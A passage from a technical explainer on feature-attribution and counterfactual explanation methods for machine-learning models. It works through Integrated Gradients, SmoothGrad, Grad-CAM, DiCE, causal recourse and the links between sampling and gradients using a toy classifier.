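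This gradient approximation is accurate for small changes but can be badly wrong about the effect of removing a feature altogether. In the toy classifier, if x1 and x2 both fall from 1 to 0.9, the gradient predicts a score of 0.8, and the real score is 0.81. If both fall to 0, it predicts −1, and the real score is 0.

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects in a 2013 competition. With five guesses per picture, they failed on 46.4% of the test set. The winner, which was trained on marked object positions, failed on 29.9%. Their own network was trained only on image labels, so the result shows that steep slopes tend to fall on the object. It is weaker evidence about what the network relied on, because a network can also use the background.

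Slopes also depend on units. If a model measures income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the slope for income becomes a thousand times larger, although nothing about the decision has changed. Multiplying by the feature's value removes this problem:

a_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

In a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives exactly what each feature adds to the score. In the toy case it gives (1, 1, 0) again, which adds up to 2 although the score is only 1. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Sharp edges in the photograph can also appear in the map when the gradient has none.

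### Saturation

A feature can matter a great deal even when its slope is near zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both methods above give x no credit, even though the score would be 0 if x were 0. This failure is called saturation. Suppose the score from a lender's model stops rising once income passes $100,000. For an applicant who earns $200,000, the slope for income is zero. This correctly shows that slightly more income would not help, but it is easy to misread as meaning that income played no part in the approval.

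Real image networks saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes fading images in from a baseline while recording Inception V4's output for the correct class. The output rose early and then barely changed, so the gradients at the full image are a poor guide to how the network reached its answer.

Occlusion avoids the problem in this example because it moves x from 2 to 0 and records the full drop. Sundararajan and colleagues note that LIME, another sampling method, can still miss the drop because the neighbourhood it samples may lie entirely within the flat region.

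### Integrated Gradients: dividing up a total

Integrated Gradients, which the same 2017 paper introduced, deals with saturation by collecting slopes along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Integrated gradients averages the feature's slope along the path and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives x its full credit of 1.

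For the toy classifier with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the input at fraction α of the path is (α, α, α), and the gradient there is (α, α, 0). Since α averages 0.5, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0). These numbers add up to 1, the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, holds because each small step along the path changes the score by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement.

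The plain gradient, (1, 1, 0), measures sensitivity at one point, where lowering either of the first two features by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.01. Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which divides the score's whole rise from 0 to 1 among the features. Both are correct, but someone who read 0.5 as a slope would expect a small change to have half its real effect.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. If the path first raised x1 to 1 and then raised x2, all the credit would go to x2, and the sum would still be 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it treats interchangeable features equally. Shapley values also do this and match Integrated Gradients on the toy classifier, but the two methods can differ. For a model that returns the smaller of two features, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated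 Gradients gives (1, 0) and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). One can argue that the smaller feature alone set the score, or that both had to rise to produce it. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

A program replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps. With a single step at the input and a zero baseline, the result is gradient times input. With the simple sum in the original paper, the toy attributions total 1.05 after 20 steps and 1.01 after 100. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct figure, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the total and add steps if it is off, but an accurate total is not evidence that the baseline was sensible.

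An attribution can still expose a real fault. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule received identical values despite having different neighbours. This made them suspect a fault, which they confirmed by examining the network's design. The network did not fully combine information about atoms and pairs of atoms, so it could not tell those atoms apart.

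### The baseline problem again

Like occlusion and KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline. With the baseline (1, 0, 0), it also gives attributions of (0, 1, 0) for the toy classifier. Any feature that equals its baseline gets an attribution of zero, because the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a health model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading and the baseline are both 0, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero even though it contributed to the high risk score.

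Other baselines also have drawbacks. A blurred copy of the picture favours fine detail, because blurring leaves large shapes mostly unchanged. Random noise matches some pixels by chance and hides their importance. Expected gradients reduces the effect of these chance matches by averaging over many baselines. In the toy example, if the baselines set x1 and x2 independently to 0 or 1 with equal chance, the average attribution is (0.375, 0.375, 0), the same as the interventional Shapley values for that case. The user still has to choose which baselines to average over. Sarpong and Commey also point out that a straight path can run through inputs unlike any in the training data, so the main objection to masking applies to gradient methods too.

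### SmoothGrad: averaging out the noise

Maps of plain gradients often look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that gradients fluctuate sharply with tiny changes in the input, since training rewards correct answers and not smooth gradients. They tracked the gradient values for one pixel while changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, yet the values changed considerably.

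Their remedy was to add random noise to the picture n times and average the gradients:

a_i = (1/n) × Σ ∂f/∂x_i (x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The SmoothGrad paper recommends setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 samples. In the toy case, noise raises x2 as often as it lowers it, so the average slope for x1 stays at 1, and the expected result is (1, 1, 0). SmoothGrad is more similar to sampling methods than it looks, because it also averages over random changes, and there is a proof that it agrees with one form of LIME.

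SmoothGrad fixes saturation only if the noise is large enough to reach the sloping region. It can also add errors. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining speckle to noisy copies with pixel values outside the valid range, and estimates this extra noise at up to 12.6%.

The original paper's evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. After inspecting 200 random images, Smilkov and colleagues judged its maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They acknowledged that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing them out would make the map less faithful.

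### Grad-CAM: stopping before the pixels

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided noisy pixel slopes by stopping the backward pass early. Their method is for convolutional networks, which turn a picture into a stack of feature maps. Each map is a small grid that records where the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM first gives feature map A_k a weight, the average slope of the class score y over all positions in the map:

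w_k = average over positions of ∂y/∂A_k(position)

It then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

L(position) = ReLU( Σ w_k × A_k(position) )

Suppose one map responds with 3 to pointed ears on the left of a picture, and another responds with 4 to a floppy ear on the right. If their weights for "cat" are 2 and −1, the left side scores 6 and the right side −4. The ReLU turns the −4 into 0, so the heatmap for "cat" shows only the left side. The weights for "dog" would differ, and so would the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted this separation because some earlier methods produced nearly identical pictures for the cat and the dog in the same photograph.

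Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. In the VGG network, the last feature maps measure 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. Such a map can locate the cat, but it can't show whether the stripes led the network to answer "tiger cat". Guided Grad-CAM restores the detail by multiplying the map by a finer one from guided backpropagation, but guided backpropagation does badly in sanity checks. Grad-CAM also loses information when it averages the slopes across positions. If a pattern raises the score at the top of a picture and lowers it equally at the bottom, its weight is 0 and it disappears from the explanation. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by keeping the slope at each position.

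In the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Either Grad-CAM is wrong or the network used the book in some way, and the maps alone are not enough to tell which.

### Transformers

Most of these methods were designed for image networks, but researchers now apply them to transformers, the networks behind large language models. A word can't be increased slightly, as a pixel value can, so researchers use the numbers that represent it. A transformer first turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and researchers take the gradient with respect to those numbers. Adding up the attributions for all the numbers in a token's embedding gives one value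 for that token. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer a model's behaviour, compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on language models and vision-language models, and found Integrated Gradients the most reliable on both.

A classifier has an obvious score to differentiate, but a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) observes that earlier gradient methods explain a single number, such as the score of one token, and proposes a version that covers the whole predicted distribution. For single tokens, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, which resembles Grad-CAM. Grad-ELLM uses gradients to weight the channels of a layer's output and combines them with the attention that the layer gives each input token. In one example, it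 is used to explain why a model produced the word "Negative".

Researchers also use gradients to study a model's internal parts. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that these researchers rediscovered gradient times input and renamed it "attribution patching". It also describes RelP, which changes the backward rules for some operations before multiplying by the input. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a single attention weight, using 64 steps.

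*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many people consider gradient methods more faithful than attention weights, because gradients directly track the model's sensitivity. This is a better reason to trust them about small changes to the input than about a whole decision, since a saturated model can depend on a word without still being sensitive to small changes in it.

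### The cost in passes

The table compares typical costs for one image, using the settings described above and those given earlier for sampling.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, part of the way |
| SmoothGrad | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20–300 | 20–300 |
| Occlusion | 441 | 0 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0 |
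| RISE | 4,000–8,000 | 0 |

A plain gradient takes thousands of times less computation than RISE, but methods that average many gradients have a smaller advantage. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, Integrated Gradients with 300 steps takes as much time as 900 queries, close to LIME's 1,000. For text, the gap depends on length. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* says the computation SHAP needs for long passages is an obstacle to large-scale use, whereas one backward pass covers every token.

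### Models without a usable gradient

Some models have no informative slopes. A decision tree that splits on whether income exceeds $40,000 gives the same score at $30,000 and $30,001, so its slope is zero for almost every applicant and undefined at the threshold. Averaging slopes along a path doesn't help, because the score changes in a single jump at the threshold and the slope is zero everywhere else. The attributions then add up to 0 even when the score has changed, which violates completeness. The same happens if a pipeline rounds a number, sorts applicants into age bands or returns only "accept" or "reject". A developer can still differentiate the smooth parts of such a pipeline, but the explanation then starts or stops at the discrete step.

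A closed service may run a differentiable network but not give customers access to its gradients. Estimating them from queries can also fail. If the service rounds its scores to two decimal places, an input change small enough to measure a local slope may not alter the reported score. A larger change would alter the score, but the result would measure the effect of a finite step, as sampling methods do.

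## How counterfactual methods find an input that changes the decision

Unlike an attribution, which explains a score, a counterfactual explains a decision. In the toy case, the classifier accepts (1, 1, 1), and (0.5, 1, 1) is a counterfactual because its score of 0.5 is no longer above the threshold. The input (0, 0, 0) is also a counterfactual. Most decisions have many counterfactuals, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule is to take the one closest to the original input.

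### An objective with two terms

Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, y′ is the score the search aims for, and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises candidates whose score misses the target, and the second penalises candidates far from the original. The parameter λ sets how much a missed target counts relative to distance. Training a network minimises a similar expression, but the search adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. An optimiser that can train the network can therefore usually run the search.

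When λ is small, the search stops short of the target to keep the distance small. Suppose it aims for 0.5 in the toy case, changes only x1, and uses the size of that change as d. The best value of x1 is 0.6 when λ = 5 and 0.51 when λ = 50. Wachter and colleagues therefore raise λ in steps until the result is close enough. Even then, the toy score stays slightly above 0.5 and the classifier still accepts the input, so it is safer to aim slightly past the threshold and check the decision with one more query.

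The result also depends on where the search starts. At (1, 1, 1), x1 and x2 have equal slopes, so a search starting there lowers both together and stops near (0.707, 0.707, 1). The changes add up to 0.586, although lowering one feature alone would take only 0.5. Wachter and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from several random points and keeping the best result.

### The distance measure decides the explanation

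The table compares three counterfactuals for the toy input under two common measures of distance.

| Counterfactual | Straight-line distance | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|
| (0.707, 0.707, 1) | 0.414 | 0.586 |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Straight-line distance squares each change before adding them up, so two moderate changes can give a smaller distance than one large change. The closest counterfactual then lowers both features to about 0.707. If distance is instead the sum of the sizes of the changes, the closest counterfactual lowers only one feature, to 0.5, and it can be either one. All three inputs lead to rejection, and nothing in the model makes one of them the true explanation, but which one a person receives would affect what they think the decision depended on.

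Wachter and colleagues show how much this matters with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. With plain squared distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, which is impossible. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so large changes to them looked cheap. The paper recommends dividing each change by how much the feature normally varies:

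d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance of the feature's values from their median. With this measure, the counterfactual for the same student kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

The search also treated race as an ordinary number and produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues corrected this by fixing race at each of its two codes in turn and keeping the result closer to the original input. The counterfactuals for both Black students then changed their race to white, while those for the three white students kept race the same.

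### Several right answers

When counterfactuals tie, a search with random starting points can give different advice to two people with identical records. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) describes two applicants with comparable finances. One learns that a salary 10,000 higher would have been enough, and the other that a co-signer and a better credit score would have been. Ezzeddine and colleagues take the difference as a sign of bias and build a search that rewards similar advice for similar people. Bias could cause the difference, but so could a near-tie, even if the model treats both applicants alike. Ties also let a lender pick a valid counterfactual that leaves race out.

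Showing several counterfactuals at once limits this freedom. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for k counterfactuals c_1 to c_k together and minimises

average loss(f(c_i), y) + λ1 × average d(c_i, x) − λ2 × det(K)

The first two terms play the same roles as in Wachter's objective, with y as the desired class. The last term rewards variety. K is a matrix with an entry 1 / (1 + d(c_i, c_j)) for each pair of counterfactuals. Its determinant, det(K), is 0 if two counterfactuals are identical and grows as they move apart. In the toy case, (0.5, 1, 1) and (1, 0.5, 1) differ by a total of 1, so the entry for the pair is 0.5 and the determinant is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Two copies of (0.5, 1, 1) would be just as close to the original, but the determinant would be 0.

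DiCE also changes the penalty for missing the target. A counterfactual only has to cross the decision threshold, but a squared penalty with a target of 1 keeps pushing the score towards 1, which encourages needlessly large changes. DiCE's penalty falls to zero once the score for the desired class passes about 0.73. After the search, DiCE resets numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision stays different.

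Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on income, credit, loan and bail data, using 500 inputs from each dataset and generating up to ten counterfactuals per input. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct. On the bail data, when the next best method generated ten counterfactuals for an input, most were duplicates or did not change the decision. Because DiCE also optimised for variety, its counterfactuals were further from the original input than those of methods that optimised only for closeness.

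Counterfactuals can also be used to predict the model's decisions on nearby inputs, by giving each input the same decision as the closest example. In tests, this did about as well with at most ten counterfactuals as LIME's surrogate did with 5,000 samples. A few counterfactuals can evidently hold a lot of information about the boundary, but only experiments with people can show whether people can use it.

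### Searching with gradients or with queries alone

DiCE and Wachter's method both follow gradients. Someone with only query access can instead try random inputs at growing distances from the original until one gets a different decision. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) lists this "growing spheres" search among the alternatives, along with genetic algorithms. In the toy case, no point within a straight-line distance of 0.414 changes the decision, and the first points beyond that distance that do are near (0.707, 0.707, 1). The search needs only labels, but when there are many features, random points rarely land in a small region where the decision changes.

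*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes another approach, CFNOW, which first finds any input that changes the decision and then refines it. A simple version for the toy case could start from (0, 0, 0) and restore features one at a time. Setting x3 and then x1 back to 1 leaves the input rejected, because x2 is still 0. Raising x2 as far as possible while keeping the input rejected then gives (1, 0.5, 1). Restoring x2 before x1 would have given (0.5, 1, 1), so the order of the steps determines which of these two equally close inputs the method finds.

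A program can also train a surrogate model to imitate the black box and then follow the surrogate's gradients. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves queries by training the surrogate to match the black box only in the regions where the search produces counterfactuals. Errors in this surrogate matter less than errors in LIME's, which reach the user because LIME's surrogate is itself the explanation. Here the surrogate is only used to find candidates, and a single query to the real model shows whether a candidate changes the decision. That query cannot show whether a closer counterfactual exists. Some methods can rule this out with a mathematical solver, but they need the model's internals.

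### Necessity, sufficiency and the missing ranking

A counterfactual gives one change that is enough to alter the decision, but it doesn't rank the features. A person who sees only (0.5, 1, 1) learns that halving x1 would have led to rejection, but not that x2 mattered equally or that x3 had no effect. The Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0) show both, but not how far x1 would have to fall to change the decision.

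*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) connects the two kinds of explanation through the necessity and sufficiency of a feature's value. Necessity is how often the decision changes when only that feature changes. Sufficiency is how often the decision stays the same when that feature is fixed and all the others vary. Counterfactuals mainly give evidence about necessity, while LIME and SHAP (the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP) are closer to measuring sufficiency.

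Suppose each toy feature is either 0 or 1. Changing x1 to 0 always leads to rejection, so its necessity is 1. With x1 fixed at 1, the classifier accepts two of the four combinations of the other features, so its sufficiency is 0.5. The same holds for x2. The necessity of x3 is 0, and the pair x1 and x2 together has a sufficiency of 1. If the classifier instead accepted any input in which x1 or x2 was 1, the necessity of x1 would fall to 0 and its sufficiency would rise to 1, and a single number for x1 could not show both changes.

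In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) proved that a feature's Shapley value is the average amount the feature adds to sufficiency. In the toy case with binary features, fixing x1 raises the chance of acceptance from 0.25 to 0.5 if nothing else is fixed, and from 0.5 to 1 if x2 is already fixed. Averaged over all orders, the increase is 0.375, which is the interventional Shapley value found earlier. Watson and colleagues argue that reporting the smallest sufficient sets of features is more informative, and their algorithm, LENS, searches for these sets.

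However, they define necessity differently, as the share of accepted cases that have the feature value. Half of the accepted toy cases have x3 = 1, so x3 gets a necessity of 0.5 even though changing it never affects the decision. Readers therefore need to know which definition a necessity score uses.

In tests on income and credit data, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues found that the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the three datasets, they could generate more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. This shows that a high rank is a poor guide to what would change a decision. It isn't strong evidence that the rankings were wrong, because one of those datasets has 20 features, which leaves 17 outside the top three. On a hospital admissions model with over 200 features, DiCE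 ranked triage data highest, while LIME ranked the patient's chief complaint highest and SHAP ranked demographic features highest. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) likewise reports that many common post-hoc methods do not reliably identify necessary or sufficient features.

### GradCFA: an attribution from the search itself

A counterfactual search that follows gradients computes many slopes along the way. Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, reuse them for an attribution. Their search adds terms to DiCE's objective that reward changing few features and staying near real examples. If it settles on a poor result, it adds random noise and tries again. Each feature's attribution is then the size of its average slope over the T steps of the search:

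a_i = | (1/T) × Σ ∂f/∂x_i (x′_t) |

This resembles Integrated Gradients, but it follows the path the search took and does not multiply the slopes by each feature's change. Suppose a toy search moves in even steps from (1, 1, 1) to (0.5, 1, 1). The average slope is 1 for x1 and 0.75 for x2. If the search had lowered x2 instead, these values would be swapped. The attribution therefore depends on an arbitrary choice between tied counterfactuals, and it describes the model along the search path more than at the original input.

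On credit approval data, GradCFA averaged 0.81 across five measures of quality, compared with 0.71 for DiCE and 0.64 for Wachter's method. But Wachter's counterfactuals were much closer to the original input, and GradCFA optimises the qualities that raise the average. Sanderson and colleagues also tuned GradCFA's settings on the test data, which gives it an advantage. They checked the attribution more directly by holding one feature fixed and repeating the search. The search found no counterfactual within its limit when they fixed previous defaults, the feature with the highest attribution. Fixing debt, which had one of the lowest attributions, hardly changed the results. On this model, the attribution reflected which features the search needed to change.

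### The kinship with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives it a different label. DeepFool, a method for attacking image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Wachter and colleagues call such a change "a counterfactual by a different name". A search for the nearest counterfactual of a dog photograph may therefore return what looks like the same photograph, now labelled "cat". This result is true of the classifier, but it doesn't show a person how the classifier distinguishes dogs from cats.

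Counterfactual methods can partly avoid imperceptible changes by using a distance that favours a few visible changes over thousands of tiny ones. This works better for a table with ten columns than for a picture. Wachter and colleagues thought that a counterfactual should also be a possible input, and that researchers needed a better way to describe natural images before counterfactual explanations could be reliable for images.

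Diffusion models are networks that learn to remove noise from images and can turn noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. *DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) uses one to explain classifiers of scanned documents. The method adds noise to a compressed version of the original page and then removes it step by step. At each step it estimates the finished page, runs the classifier on the estimate, and uses the gradient to nudge the page towards the desired class. A second gradient pulls the page back towards the original. Afterwards the method restores any patches whose changes aren't needed for the new label, and a map shows what changed. The result can reveal the influence of fonts or page layout, which is hard to show in a heatmap.

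Saifullah and colleagues observed that even with a realistic generator, direct guidance by the classifier tended to produce adversarial examples. They therefore compare the classifier's gradient in each patch with the direction in which the diffusion model itself would move towards the class, and discard the gradient where the two differ too much. This makes the pictures easier to understand, but the explanation may leave out a pattern that the classifier relies on if the diffusion model does not associate that pattern with the class.

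### Changes nobody could make

Even with tabular data, a counterfactual close to the original input can be useless as advice. When a model placed a 22-year-old single woman in the lower income group, one of DiCE's suggestions was to have a master's degree and be 65, married and male. For a person classed as overweight, GradCFA's examples all reduced height as well as weight.

A counterfactual should be plausible, meaning it resembles a real case, and actionable, meaning the person could bring it about. A higher credit score would be plausible for Alice, the mortgage applicant, but she couldn't change it directly. Programs check plausibility by measuring the distance to real examples or by rejecting outliers. To make results actionable, DiCE lets users hold features constant or limit their range, and GradCFA can also allow age to increase but not decrease.

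A counterfactual can be informative even when the person cannot make the change. One of DiCE's counterfactuals for a bail applicant changed the person's race to white, which gives an auditor good reason to investigate the model. A program should therefore exclude such changes when it gives advice but keep them when it looks for discrimination.

### Changing an input and changing the world

Karimi and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which applies even when every suggested change is possible. A counterfactual changes some of the model's inputs and holds the rest fixed, but in life one change often causes others. They imagine an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, and a model that approves the loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. The applicant is $25,000 short, so an ordinary counterfactual would raise the salary to $100,000 or the savings to $30,000.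 But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough for approval because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The ordinary counterfactual therefore overstates the raise needed by $15,000. In other cases, side effects can cancel the benefit, so the decision stays the same even if the person follows the advice.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the closest input. They use a causal model, a set of equations for how the features affect one another, to predict how each possible action would change the other features. The classifier is then applied to the result. They tested this on 50 credit applicants whom a model had rated as risky. Advice that ignored causal effects required on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression model and 65% more with a decision tree. For one 32-year-old,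 the ordinary advice was to wait six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and apply for a loan $800 smaller, which would also shorten the repayment period.

These figures hold only if the causal equations are right, and Karimi and colleagues estimated those equations by fitting straight lines to the data. Nobody tested the advice by following it. Wachter and colleagues had avoided causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also point out that people can use a counterfactual to check their records for mistakes. Changing one input alone makes sense for this purpose, even if the same counterfactual would be poor career advice, because correcting a mistyped salary has no effect on the applicant's savings.

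### When the model changes

The nearest counterfactual is also fragile because it lies just past the threshold, where a small change to the model can reverse the decision. If the lender in the savings example retrains its model and the new one requires $230,000, the applicant who reached exactly $225,000 is rejected again.

Tan and colleagues explain why this is likely to happen. The space between two classes often contains few real examples, so the training data do little to determine where the boundary lies. Models that are equally accurate overall can disagree there, and the nearest counterfactual usually falls in that region. Their method, DensityFlow, guides the search towards places where examples of the desired class are common. It estimates where these places are by training a network to recognise the real classes and an extra class of random noise. Real examples are plentiful where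 the network's score for the desired class is far above its score for noise.

Tan and colleagues report that their counterfactuals were more consistently valid across different models than those of earlier methods. They also note that a stricter standard can move the counterfactual further from the original input or make it impossible to find. Agreement among models trained for the same task only partly protects against retraining, because a lender may train the next model on new data or tighten its policy, and no search can predict those changes from the current model. The lender could remove this risk by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period.

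## Mathematical results: why sampling can stand in for gradients

Someone who can only query a model can still estimate its gradient by changing one feature at a time, or by randomly changing all the features at once. If the random changes follow a suitable known distribution, the model's scores alone determine the average gradient over the area that the changes cover. A similar identity holds for masks. These estimates require extra queries to make up for the missing gradient information.

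### Average slopes from noisy copies

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compares SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME adds the same normally distributed noise as SmoothGrad, but queries only the score of each noisy copy and fits a linear surrogate to the scores by least squares. Unlike ordinary LIME, it masks nothing, gives every copy the same weight and sets no limit on the number of features.

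Agarwal and colleagues proved that as the number of copies grows, both methods settle on the same explanation:

explanation = V⁻¹ × cov(z, f(z))

Here z is a noisy copy of the input, V is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(z, f(z)) lists the covariance of each feature with the score. If the noise is independent for each feature and has standard deviation σ, the value for feature i is

cov(z_i, f(z)) / σ²

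For C-LIME, this is the textbook formula for a least-squares slope. It is more surprising that SmoothGrad gives the same result, because the formula contains no derivative. The link is Stein's lemma, a result in statistics which states that for this kind of noise

cov(z_i, f(z)) = σ² × E[ ∂f/∂x_i (z) ]

The lemma uses integration by parts to move the derivative from the model, which an outsider cannot differentiate, to the bell curve, whose formula they know. The bell curve's slope at a distance e from the centre is −e/σ² times its height.

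The toy classifier f = x1 × x2 illustrates this. A noisy copy of (1, 1, 1) has the score (1 + e1)(1 + e2) = 1 + e1 + e2 + e1e2. The covariance of this score with e1 is σ², because only the term e1 contributes. Dividing by σ² gives x1 a value of 1. By the same reasoning, x2 gets 1 and x3 gets 0, so C-LIME returns (1, 1, 0), the same as SmoothGrad.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but SmoothGrad and C-LIME can differ if the score jumps. Suppose a decision tree gives a score of 1 to incomes above $40,000 and 0 to the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of $10,000. For an applicant who earns $45,000, SmoothGrad returns 0, because the slope is zero at almost every noisy copy. C-LIME, which uses queries instead of gradients, gives a more useful answer, a rise of 0.035 in the score for each extra $1,000.

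### What the noise smooths away

Sarpong and Commey describe SmoothGrad's output as the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at each input is the original model's average score over noisy copies of that input. Neither this description nor the covariance formula applies if a program averages the absolute values of the slopes. For the toy classifier with σ = 1, averaging absolute values gives x1 a value of 1.17 instead of 1.

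Smoothing a model can change its explanation. Suppose the toy score also includes a small ripple, 0.01 × sin(100 × x3). The ripple never moves the score by more than 0.01, but it is so steep that the plain gradient at (1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 1, 0.86). With noise of σ = 0.1, the ripple averages out and the explanation is (1, 1, 0) again. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that taking the gradient amplifies rapid variations in the model, while averaging over perturbations suppresses them. The smoothed explanation is usually better for finding what mainly produced the score, but it can hide real sensitivity to tiny changes, which adversarial examples exploit.

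Smoothing also makes explanations more stable. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the expected explanations of two nearby inputs differ by at most an amount proportional to the model's steepest slope divided by σ. More noise therefore gives steadier explanations, though they describe a wider area around the input.

### The same argument for masks

Stein's lemma does not apply to RISE or ordinary LIME, because they mask features instead of adding noise. But a similar identity holds for masks, and its proof requires only simple algebra.

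Suppose a random mask keeps each feature with probability p, independently of the others. Let M_i be 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 if it removes it. Let K_i be the mean score over masks that keep the feature, and R_i the mean score over masks that remove it. The overall mean score is then p × K_i + (1 − p) × R_i, so

cov(M_i, score) = p × (K_i − overall mean) = p(1 − p) × (K_i − R_i)

The least-squares slope is this covariance divided by the variance of M_i, which is p(1 − p). That leaves

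slope_i = K_i − R_i

Because the features are masked independently, a surrogate fitted to all of them at once has these same slopes. RISE reports K_i, which can be rewritten as

RISE_i = overall mean + (1 − p) × slope_i

The overall mean and the factor 1 − p are the same for every feature, so RISE and the linear surrogate rank the features in the same order. In the toy case with p = 0.5, the overall mean is 0.25 and the slopes are (0.5, 0.5, 0). RISE therefore gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for x1 and x2, and 0.25 for x3.

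The slope K_i − R_i is the derivative of the mean score with respect to the probability of keeping feature i. If the masks keep x1 with probability p1 and x2 with probability p2, the toy classifier's mean score is p1 × p2. Its derivative with respect to p1 is p2, which is 0.5 here. Masking therefore also measures the gradient of an averaged model, but the average is over masks instead of noise.

This derivation applies to RISE's masks before the method enlarges and shifts them. Enlarging gives some pixels values between 0 and 1 and makes neighbouring pixels tend to appear and disappear together, so a pixel's RISE value partly reflects the effects of its neighbours. Suppose in the toy case the mask for x3 copies the mask for x1 half the time and is independent of it otherwise. RISE's value for x3 then rises from 0.25 to 0.375, although x3 still has no effect. A regression on all three features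 would still give x3 a slope of 0, because it separates the effect of x3 from that of x1.

### The price of having no gradients

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out how many noisy copies are enough to bring the explanation within a distance ε of its expected value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For SmoothGrad, this number is

C × (G / ε)² × ln(d / δ)

where d is the number of features, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient and C is a constant. For C-LIME, it is

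C × d × ln(d / δ) / m²

where m is the smallest of four quantities that depend on ε, σ and the length of the input vector. The important difference is the extra factor d. One gradient contains d slopes, while one query returns a single number.

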